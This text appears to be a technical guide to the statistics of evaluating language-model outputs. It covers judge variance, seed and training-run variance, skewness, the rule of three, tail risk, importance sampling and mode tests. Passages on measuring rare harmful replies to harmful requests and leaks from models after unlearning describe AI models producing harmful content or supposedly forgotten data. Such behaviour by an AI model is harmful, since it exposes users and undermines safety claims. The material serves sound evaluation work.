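Differences between judges can contribute far more variance than prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate four models' replies to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of judges, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and only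 2.7% from prompt wording.

These are shares of the variance of an average. Messing notes that noise between repeated generations was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance after averaging, so the safety result doesn't show that the models behaved consistently. A judge's random errors also inflate the variance within prompts. If a model always passes but its judge wrongly fails 5% of generations at random, two generations will get different verdicts 9.5% of the time.

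When there are more than two or three sources of variance, evaluators usually fit a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates all the variances together. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) did this for NIST with 22 models and three benchmarks.

### Twenty evaluations of the same models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary when only the evaluation seed changes. They ran nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.8. The models and questions stayed fixed, so the variation came from within prompts. It was greatest on the two small sets, AIME'24 with 30 problems and AMC'23 with 40.

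The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points, but the upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because an average of 30 independent pass/fail results cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's later results, which use ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on AIME'24 run from 0 to 8.9 points.

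Those results allow a rough split of the variance into parts within and between problems. DeepSeek's R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The variance within problems is therefore about 30 × 0.048² = 0.069, a third of the total of 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. But with only ten runs, the 95% chi-square interval for the standard deviation is 3.3 to 8.8 points, so the share within problems could be anything from a sixth to all of the total. Results for each problem would give a much better estimate than ten averages.

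The noise was enough to overturn published claims. Developers of the Open-RS models, which were made by training R1-Distill further, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Open-RS1, for example, averaged 28.9% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the original. They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. For a claim about similar problems in general, the standard error of a single R1-Distill run is about 8.3 points. Running more seeds on the same 30 problems would reduce this error but not to zero, because it reduces only the noise within problems.

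### Training the same model three times

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) changed the training seed instead. They work for a Greek company that fine-tunes models (trains existing models further) to reason in Greek. After interpreting several small differences between training methods, they trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 three times, changing only the seed. At temperature 0, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item Greek reasoning test.

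The standard deviation is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7, more than any effect of data or method they had measured by comparing single runs. They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points. That fits the range, which is 2.3 times the sampling error, but the standard deviation is only 1.3 times. The fairest comparison depends on whether ±3.4 is a standard error or a 95% margin. A simple calculation for 1,000 items at 76% gives a standard error of 1.35 points and a 95% margin of 2.6, so ±3.4 looks more like a 95% margin. Its standard error would then be about 1.7, and the standard deviation between runs would be 2.5 times that.

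Three runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% chi-square interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation, and even that assumes normally distributed scores. Two of the runs are close together and the third is far below them, so the scores may not be normal and may instead form separate clusters of successful and failed runs.

Other behaviour varied little between the three models. All three reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. By contrast, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore needs to measure variation between training runs separately for each behaviour that matters.

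### Bias and variance in a model's errors

When each prompt has a target score t, the average squared error on that prompt is the squared *bias*, (mean − t)², plus the variance. For a pass/fail score with a target of 1, Model C's average squared error on every prompt is 0.2, with 0.04 from squared bias and 0.16 from variance, while Model D's error comes entirely from bias.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that fails erratically has high variance. They defined *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance, and estimated it from at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety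 questions.

Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

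A higher share does not necessarily mean more erratic behaviour. If a model's pass rate on every question rises from 20% to 80%, its variance stays at 0.16 but its error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%. This makes comparisons between models of different ability hard to interpret. It matters less when comparing longer and shorter answers, since their accuracy was similar. On the multiple-choice tests, each sample's prompt also had a different random set of worked examples, so some of the measured variance comes from the prompt rather than the randomness of generation.

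Variance is easier to reduce than bias, at least when a model is answering questions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities from E attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually cannot undo its actions and start again.

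## Comparing skewness and rare outputs

Unusually high and unusually low scores both increase the variance. A customer-service model that is occasionally much too casual can therefore have the same variance as one that is occasionally much too formal. Skewness distinguishes the two models because cubing a score's difference from the mean keeps its sign.

### Sample skewness and D'Agostino's test

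The sample skewness of n scores is

g₁ = m₃ / m₂^(3/2),

where m₂ is the average squared distance from the sample mean and m₃ is the average cubed distance. If the scores are normally distributed, the true skewness is 0 and the standard error of g₁ is about √(6/n). That is 0.24 for 100 generations and 0.45 for 30.

An evaluator could divide g₁ by this standard error and compare the result with 1.96, but in small samples g₁ has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In 1970 Ralph D'Agostino published a transformation that largely corrects for this. It uses the exact variance of g₁ for normal scores, v = 6(n − 2)/((n + 1)(n + 3)), and the excess kurtosis of g₁, k, which also has a known formula. The test statistic is

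Z = δ asinh(g₁/(α√v)),

where asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, W² = √(2k + 4) − 1, δ = 1/√(ln W) and α² = 2/(W² − 1). The evaluator rejects H₀ when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 100 generations, k is 0.28 and this happens when g₁ is more than about 0.47 from zero. With 30 generations, k is 0.56 and the threshold is about 0.81. Statistical software often runs a similar test of kurtosis alongside it and combines the two, as Stata's *sktest* command does.

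The null hypothesis here is that the scores are normal, which is a stronger claim than symmetry. g₁ varies much more than the test assumes when the distribution is symmetric but has heavy tails. For example, the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, is symmetric, but the variance of g₁ is about 63/n instead of 6/n. In large samples, the test would wrongly indicate asymmetry about 55% of the time.

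For pass/fail scores the test adds nothing, because the mean determines the skewness as well as the variance.

### Why small samples hide skewness

A sample of n scores cannot have a skewness of any size. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews a limit that Wilkins proved in 1944 and that later statisticians kept rediscovering:

|g₁| ≤ (n − 2)/√(n − 1).

A sample's skewness is largest in magnitude when all its scores are equal except one. For 30 generations, this maximum is 5.20. Model B, which uses slang in 2% of its generations, has a true skewness of −5.24, so no sample of 30 can have a skewness that extreme.

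Sample skewness is usually well below the true skewness, even when the limit is high enough for a sample to match it. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a lognormal distribution with a skewness of 6.18. The limit for 50 values is 6.86, but the average sample skewness was 2.62. Much of a distribution's skewness can come from values so rare that most samples contain too few of them.

Model B's sample skewness depends almost entirely on how many slang replies the evaluator happens to draw. The table assumes that the other scores are normally distributed.

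| Slang replies in 100 generations | Chance of this number | Sample skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | usually between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 27% | about −6.0 |
| 2 | 27% | about −5.2 |
| 3 | 18% | about −4.6 |
| 4 | 9% | about −4.1 |

With 30 generations, the chance of drawing no slang rises to 55%, and more than half of all samples have a skewness near zero.

A single reply can therefore move the estimate from about 0 to −6. D'Agostino's test rejects normality for Model B in about 87% of samples of 100 and 48% of samples of 30. These rates are only slightly higher than the chance that a sample contains any slang. An evaluator who read the few lowest-scoring replies would learn as much, and would also know what had gone wrong.

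Skewness is also a poor guide to how bad a model is. In the table, skewness moves towards zero as slang replies increase. Model A, which uses slang in 20% of its generations, has a skewness of only −1.5. A developer who updated Model B and saw its skewness shrink could not tell whether the slang had become rarer or more common.

### What a clean sample shows

If the developer's real worry is slang, it is simpler to estimate how often slang occurs. The difficult case is a sample with no failures at all. A model that fails with probability f produces n clean generations in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

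n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate when n independent generations contain no failures. The limit is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of the two-sided intervals for ordinary rates.

If 100 generations contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. If those generations came from Model B, their standard deviation would look right and their skewness would be near zero, but the model's true failure rate of 2% would still be within that limit. The rule cannot recover failures that the sample missed, but it limits how common they could be.

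The rule also shows how many generations strong claims require. To support a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 generations without a failure. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000, and for one below 1 in a million, about 3 million. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. These figures assume independent generations from the right prompt population and a judge that misses no failures.

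### Quantiles and the average of the worst outputs

When failures differ in severity, the evaluator can look at the low end of the score distribution instead of counting failures. One option is to report a low *quantile*, which is the score below which a given share of generations falls. For example, 5% of generations score below the 5th percentile. Another option is to report the average of the worst 5% of scores, called tail value at risk or expected shortfall in finance.

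| | Intended scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1st percentile | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |

The 5th percentile misses Model B's slang because the slang makes up only 2% of generations. The average of the worst 5% includes it and reflects how bad the worst replies are.

Estimating the 1st percentile or the average of the worst 5% still requires a large enough sample. The lowest score among n generations is below the true 1st percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 generations and reaches 95% at 299, about the number that the rule of three requires for a 1% limit. In a sample of 100, the average of the worst 5% uses just five scores, and it looks normal whenever the sample contains no slang.

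Cox mentions quantiles and L-moments (averages built from the ordered scores) as alternatives for readers who distrust skewness. Some of these aren't dominated by a single extreme score, but that can be a disadvantage here. One common measure of asymmetry compares the distances from the median to the upper and lower quartiles. This measure is about −0.01 for Model B, because it ignores everything outside the middle half of the scores.

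*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM, 2024) was an early application of these ideas to language models. It combined eight automatic measures into one score per output and compared models by *second-order stochastic dominance*. One model dominates another if, for every p, the average of its worst p% of scores is at least as high as the other's. By this criterion, the intended formality distribution beats both Model A and Model B, although all three have the same mean.

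No finite sample can establish dominance at every p, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how badly each pair of models violated it and tested those violations. The choice of method mattered most for Flan-T5, which came sixth when they ranked models by mean win rate, a common benchmark summary, but close to last in all their other rankings. They also warn against using the standard deviation to measure risk, since it can count against a model whose unusual outputs are unusually good.

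### Sampling from models that had supposedly forgotten

Many evaluations generate one reply per prompt at temperature 0, which can miss failures that ordinary users will encounter. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports this problem in evaluations of *unlearning*, further training meant to remove particular information from a model.

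One of their models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. At temperature 0, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. When they sampled answers at random, it still produced correct ones, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

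They calculated this limit with the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method, which gives almost the same answer as the rule of three when a sample contains no leaks. A high limit doesn't by itself prove that a model leaks, because 28 answers with no leaks also give a 95% limit just above 10%. With 1,024 answers per question, the number they used in their other tests, a limit above 10% would require about 87 leaks. The correct answers they observed are more direct evidence that unlearning had failed.

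In another test, they drew 1,024 answers to a single question about a fictitious author from models that had undergone different kinds of unlearning. Some pairs of models leaked equally at temperature 0 but had very different distributions of leakage when sampled. They also tested three models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing safeguards, and measurements at temperature 0 consistently understated how toxic the replies were.

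For leakage scores between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the whole cumulative distribution. Their bound covers every threshold at once, but with 1,024 answers and 95% confidence it adds 3.8 percentage points to the observed rate. An evaluator who fixes one threshold in advance can get a much lower upper limit by converting the scores to pass/fail. If no answers fail, that limit is 0.3%.

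They also propose a quicker score for use during development, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation, where lower is better. This score can mislead when each output either leaks or doesn't. A model that leaks half the time scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while one that always leaks scores 1, because its standard deviation is 0. The upper limit on the leak probability doesn't have this problem.

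All these limits apply to fixed prompts. A model that does not reveal a secret in 1,024 answers to one question may still reveal it when a user asks in a different way.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 30,000 generations for every prompt is rarely practical. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number by drawing generations from a different model, the *proposal*, which fails more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

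Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test produces generation x in response to a given prompt, q(x) the probability under the proposal, and h(x) equal 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate f is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible generations. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

f = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over generations from the proposal, where each failure has a *weight* of w(x) = p(x)/q(x). To estimate f, the evaluator draws n generations from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure the original model can.

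Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 generations. The proposal fails half the time and makes every failing output 5,000 times as likely, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 generations from the proposal will fail, so the estimated failure rate is about (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is 4.5% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million generations to be as precise.

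The gain is this large only because all the failures have the same weight. In general the variance of the estimate is

(E_q[w²h] − f²)/n,

where E_q is an average over the proposal's generations. A few very large weights can make it enormous. They are hard to avoid with text, because the weight of a reply is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens just 5% more probability than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

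The ideal proposal would generate only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal f, and the variance would be 0. But the evaluator could build this proposal only if they already knew which outputs are failures and how likely each one is.

### When the weights fail

The most dangerous error happens when the proposal rarely produces the most common kind of failure. Suppose again that the model fails once in 10,000 generations, but that 10% of its failures are slang and 90% are insults. The proposal produces slang in half its generations and an insult only once in 10,000. Each slang output then has a weight of 1/50,000, and each insult has a weight of 0.9.

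About 95% of samples of 500 from this proposal contain no insults. Those samples give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 4.5%. Most of the remaining samples contain one insult, which raises the estimate to 18 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is far too low and looks precise.

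*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in general, the number of generations needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(x | failure)/q(x)) over failures as the original model produces them. D measures how badly the proposal matches the failures that the evaluator wants to count. e^D is 2 in the example with equal weights and about 3,000 in the example with insults. The figure of 3,000 is only a rough guide, since 74% of samples of that size would still contain no insults.

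With fewer samples than required, the estimate is likely to be too low because, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, the sample doesn't yet include the weights that account for most of the probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the sample's own variance to decide whether it is large enough. In the example, the variance looks small because the insults are missing from the sample.

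A common remedy for unstable estimates is to cap the weights at some maximum, one of several methods that *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) reviews. A cap reduces the variance but can only lower the estimated failure rate, which can make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who caps weights should therefore also report the uncapped result. Trying several proposal distributions is a better check, because one may often produce a kind of failure that another rarely does.

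### Estimating harm rates near 1 in 10,000

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful replies. They first showed that such replies are more widespread than one generation per prompt suggests. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the safeguards, and sampled 10,000 replies to each.

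| Requests with a harmful reply | One reply at temperature 0 | At least one of 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly labelled 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, even a safe model would appear to give a harmful reply to 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that such errors were rarer, at least for its replies.

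To estimate the probability of harm for each request, Angell and colleagues sampled from a copy of each model altered to produce harmful replies more often. They kept the copy close enough to the original to limit the variation in the weights, and chose its settings using a tenth of the requests. For most requests, their estimates from 1,000 generations closely matched ordinary estimates from 10,000. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and the gains were largest where these were rarest.

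The validation is weakest for the rarest outputs. The comparison excludes requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. When there was exactly one, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5 to 560 in a million, so agreement with that estimate proves little. Some of the paper's estimates are far below one in a million, which is too low to check in practice by ordinary sampling. An estimate that low could mean that harmful replies are extremely rare, or that the altered copy seldom produces the kind of harmful reply that the original gives.

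Small changes in wording had large effects. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% in the version with the highest estimate. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a very poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

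Angell and colleagues deal with this by estimating the distribution of harm probabilities across requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of N new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^N. For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it. Using 30% of the rewritten requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request probably fell on both sides, which would make prediction easier than for entirely new requests.

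The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors of commercial models don't have. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. For a long conversation, the evaluator would have to multiply the probability ratios across all replies and simulate the user.

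## Detecting more than one mode

Suppose 70% of a customer-service model's replies have formality scores close to 0.8 and the other 30% have scores close to 0.3. A developer who intended a single style would want to know that there are two, and where they come from.

### What several modes can mean

Two modes can come from the randomness of generation, as when Model E writes casually 30% of the time whatever the prompt. They can also come from a mixture of prompts, as when Model F always writes casually on 30% of prompts, perhaps those that contain slang, and formally on the rest. In tests of ability, a mixture of easy and hard questions also produces two modes.

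As with Models C and D, only repeated generations distinguish Model E from Model F. With five generations per prompt, Model E uses both styles on 83% of prompts (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵), and Model F never does. If a model falls between the two, the number of casual replies varies more from prompt to prompt than it would under a binomial distribution with a single rate. The evaluator should look at individual scores rather than prompt averages, because averaging can create extra modes. Averages of five replies from Model E cluster around six values (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8), depending on how many replies are casual, although the individual scores have only two modes.

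A third possible cause is training. If some runs of a training recipe succeed and others fail, the scores of the resulting models form two groups. To detect these groups, the evaluator needs one score from each of many runs, because extra generations from one finished model give no information about how other runs turned out.

A model that simulates a divided population should produce several modes, and UnpredictaBench includes mixtures among its target distributions. Most of the tests below take a single mode as H₀, so they suit a reference distribution with only one mode.

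### When two groups form two peaks

Two groups of outputs do not always produce two peaks. Take an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −d and d and the same standard deviation σ. Setting the derivative of its density to zero gives

x = d tanh(dx/σ²).

The midpoint, x = 0, always solves this. For positive x, tanh(u) is less than u, so the right-hand side is less than d²x/σ². If d is at most σ, this bound is at most x, so there is no other solution and the density has one peak, in the middle. If d is greater than σ, the midpoint becomes a valley with a peak on each side. The means are 2d apart, so the mixture has two peaks only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

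If each style of reply has a standard deviation of 0.05, the two average formality scores must therefore differ by more than 0.1. Groups of unequal size need a wider gap, about 3.3 standard deviations for a 90/10 mixture. Random errors by the judge increase the spread of both groups and can merge their peaks.

An evaluator has to decide whether to look for two peaks, using a test of modes, or for two groups, using a mixture model.

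### The bimodality coefficient

The quickest check uses only the skewness and the kurtosis:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

Kurtosis here is the excess kurtosis plus 3. The coefficient cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 for any distribution with only two values. Model A, which scores 0 on 20% of generations and 1 on the rest, has a skewness of −1.5 and a kurtosis of 3.25, so its coefficient is (2.25 + 1)/3.25 = 1. A normal distribution has a coefficient of 1/3. Evaluators usually take a coefficient above 5/9 (about 0.556), the value for a uniform distribution, as a sign of two modes.

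Skewness can push the coefficient of a single-peaked distribution up to the threshold of 5/9 or past it. The exponential distribution has one peak, but its skewness of 2 and kurtosis of 9 give a coefficient of exactly 5/9. Formality scores with density 4x³ between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.8 and a single peak at 1, but their coefficient is 0.569. The coefficient can also stay below the threshold when a distribution has two peaks. An equal mixture of two normals with the same standard deviation has two peaks once the means are more than two standard deviations apart, but its coefficient passes 5/9 only when they are about 3.7 apart.

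Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) show in *Good things peak in pairs* that the bimodality coefficient can be misleading when data are skewed. In their made-up sets of 100 values from 1 to 11, a heavily skewed set with one peak scored higher than a similar set with two clear peaks. They also note that the coefficient has no known distribution under H₀, so it gives no p-value. For small samples, they recommend using corrected estimates of skewness and excess kurtosis, and adding 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)) to the excess kurtosis instead of 3.

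Kurtosis alone is no better. Model A's kurtosis of 3.25 is close to the normal distribution's 3, and *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* excludes kurtosis from its method because unequal mixtures often have near-normal values.

### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test uses the cumulative distribution, the share of scores at or below each value. If a distribution has a single peak, its density rises up to the peak and falls after it, so the cumulative curve bends first upwards and then downwards. The *dip* is the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative curve and the closest curve of this shape.

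To get a p-value, the evaluator draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and finds the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) uses the uniform because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution most likely to cause a false alarm. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* gives a 5% threshold of 0.037 for 200 scores. The threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it is about 0.05 for 100 scores and 0.017 for 1,000.

 

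For two narrow, well-separated groups, the dip is half the smaller group's share. A single-peaked curve can jump only at its peak, so it must rise gradually through the smaller group's step, and the best fit runs through the middle of the step. Model A's dip is about 0.2/2 = 0.1, twice the threshold for 100 generations, so the test almost always detects its second mode with a sample of that size. Model B uses slang in 2% of generations, so its dip is only about 0.01. The test would usually miss this mode even with 1,000 generations, because the threshold doesn't fall to 0.01 until nearly 3,000.

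### Silverman's bandwidth test

Silverman's test smooths the data with a *kernel density estimate*, which replaces each score with a normal curve of standard deviation h, the *bandwidth*, and averages the curves. A tiny h gives a peak at every distinct score, and a large h merges them all into one. With normal curves, the number of peaks never rises as h grows, so there is a smallest bandwidth that leaves a single peak, called the *critical bandwidth* h₁. If the distribution has two well-separated modes, h₁ is large because merging them takes heavy smoothing.

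The evaluator judges whether h₁ is too large using a bootstrap:

1. Find h₁ for the n observed scores.
2. Draw n scores from the data with replacement and add normal noise with standard deviation h₁ to each. This is the same as sampling from the smoothed, single-peaked estimate.
3. Rescale the new scores about their mean by 1/√(1 + h₁²/S²), because the noise has increased their variance.
4. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample.
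5. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of new samples whose critical bandwidth is at least h₁.

The same procedure can test for at most two modes, or any other number, by using the smallest bandwidth that leaves that many.

*On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates* (Silverman, 1981) proved that as the sample grows, the critical bandwidth shrinks to zero if H₀ is true and stays above a positive value if there are more modes than H₀ allows. It also warned that the bootstrap might reject too rarely. At exactly h₁, the estimate has a flat shoulder where the second peak has just disappeared, and the peak easily reappears in samples drawn from that estimate.

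### Power at different sample sizes

Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal confirmed in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* that both tests are very conservative. They drew 500 samples of 1,000 values from each of ten single-peaked distributions. At a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, the dip test rejected H₀ in at most 0.2% of samples and Silverman's test in at most 2.8%.

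That caution reduces power. The table gives their results at the 0.05 threshold for three distributions with two modes. It also includes Hall and York's (2001) correction to Silverman's test, which requires the evaluator to state the interval in which modes may lie, and a new test by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues. The new test uses a statistic equivalent to the dip, but draws its comparison samples from a smoothed, single-peaked version of the data instead of a uniform distribution.

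| Distribution and sample size | Dip | Silverman | Hall and York | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, 50 | 51% | 0% | 58% | 72% |
| Easy case, 100 | 95% | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| Easy case, 200 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard case, 50 | 5% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Hard case, 100 | 7% | 0% | 34% | 29% |
| Hard case, 200 | 10% | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| Small second mode, 50 | 0.4% | 0% | 86% | 6% |
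| Small second mode, 100 | 0% | 0.4% | 100% | 5% |
| Small second mode, 200 | 0% | 37% | 100% | 28% |

The Hall and York test is by far the best at finding a small second mode, and its interval is easy to choose for scores bounded between 0 and 1. But its false alarm rate is less reliable, and reached 11% for one single-peaked distribution at a sample size of 200.

A non-significant dip test on 100 generations is weak evidence of a single mode. In the software examples in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, Maechler notes that 100 values drawn equally from two normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart usually give no significant result.

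### Comparing one normal distribution with two

To look for groups instead of peaks, the evaluator can fit one normal distribution to the scores, then a mixture of two, and ask whether the mixture fits much better. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic,

LR = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probability density that each fitted model gives to the data. One normal has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. A mixture of two with the same standard deviation has four, because it adds a second mean and the second group's share, w.

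In ordinary problems, if the simpler model is true, LR follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters, here two. This result assumes that H₀ corresponds to a single point inside the parameter range and that the likelihood is smoothly curved around that point. Neither assumption holds for mixtures. A single normal is a mixture with w = 0, which is at the edge of the range, and when w is 0 the second mean can take any value without changing the fit. Likewise, when the two means are equal, w can take any value. The fitting procedure in effect searches every possible position for a second group and keeps the best, which makes LR larger than the theory predicts.

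A *parametric bootstrap* replaces the chi-square distribution with a simulated one. The evaluator generates, for example, 999 data sets of size n from the fitted single normal, fits both models to each and records LR. If 12 of the 999 values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The evaluator needs to fit each mixture from several starting points, because the fitting procedure can settle on a poor solution. If the two groups may have different standard deviations, the evaluator also has to set a minimum for them, because the likelihood can otherwise grow without limit as one group shrinks onto a single score.

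Many analysts instead use an information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Here AIC selects two groups when LR exceeds 4, and BIC does so when LR exceeds 2 ln n, which is 12.8 for 600 scores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, applied both criteria to two samples of 600 values, each drawn from an equal mixture of two normals 2.5 standard deviations apart. AIC and BIC selected two groups for both samples, but a test of modes gave p-values of 0.251 and 0.055. The two mixtures differ only in scale and position, so the gap between the p-values is due to chance.

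Mixture comparisons are more sensitive partly because they assume more. Their H₀ is a normal distribution, so a skewed distribution with one peak can also lead to rejection. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) simulated 1,760 combinations of distance, group size, skew and sample size. AIC classified nearly all the distributions as bimodal, and skew made the bimodality coefficient, the dip test and AIC more likely to indicate two modes. For formality scores, an evaluator can reduce this problem by using beta distributions, which can be skewed, instead of normal ones.

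The choice of method can greatly change the result. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* covers 22,283 genes measured in about 200 patients. The dip test rejected a single mode for 8 genes, while an index based on mixtures passed its recommended cutoff for 1,596. If every gene had a single mode and the dip test's false alarm rate were actually 5%, the test would have rejected a single mode for about 1,100 genes.

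Mixture models have the practical advantage of estimating each group's size and the probability that a given reply belongs to it. The evaluator can then read replies from both groups and check whether they differ in kind.

### Ties and rating scales

The dip and bandwidth tests assume continuous scores, but many judges give whole-number ratings. Suppose the ratings from 1 to 5 have shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They have one peak, at 3, but their cumulative curve also jumps by 0.2 at ratings 2 and 4. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at the peak, so the dip is 0.1. That exceeds the 5% threshold once there are more than about 30 ratings, so the test wrongly finds more than one peak, and more data makes this error more certain.

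Silverman's test has a similar problem. The critical bandwidth, the smallest that smooths these ratings into one peak, is about 0.4 however large the sample is. The bootstrap samples contain no ties, and their critical bandwidths shrink as n grows. In a mixture with unequal standard deviations, one group can collapse onto a common rating. Even a scale from 0 to 100 acts as a coarse one if the judge favours multiples of 5.

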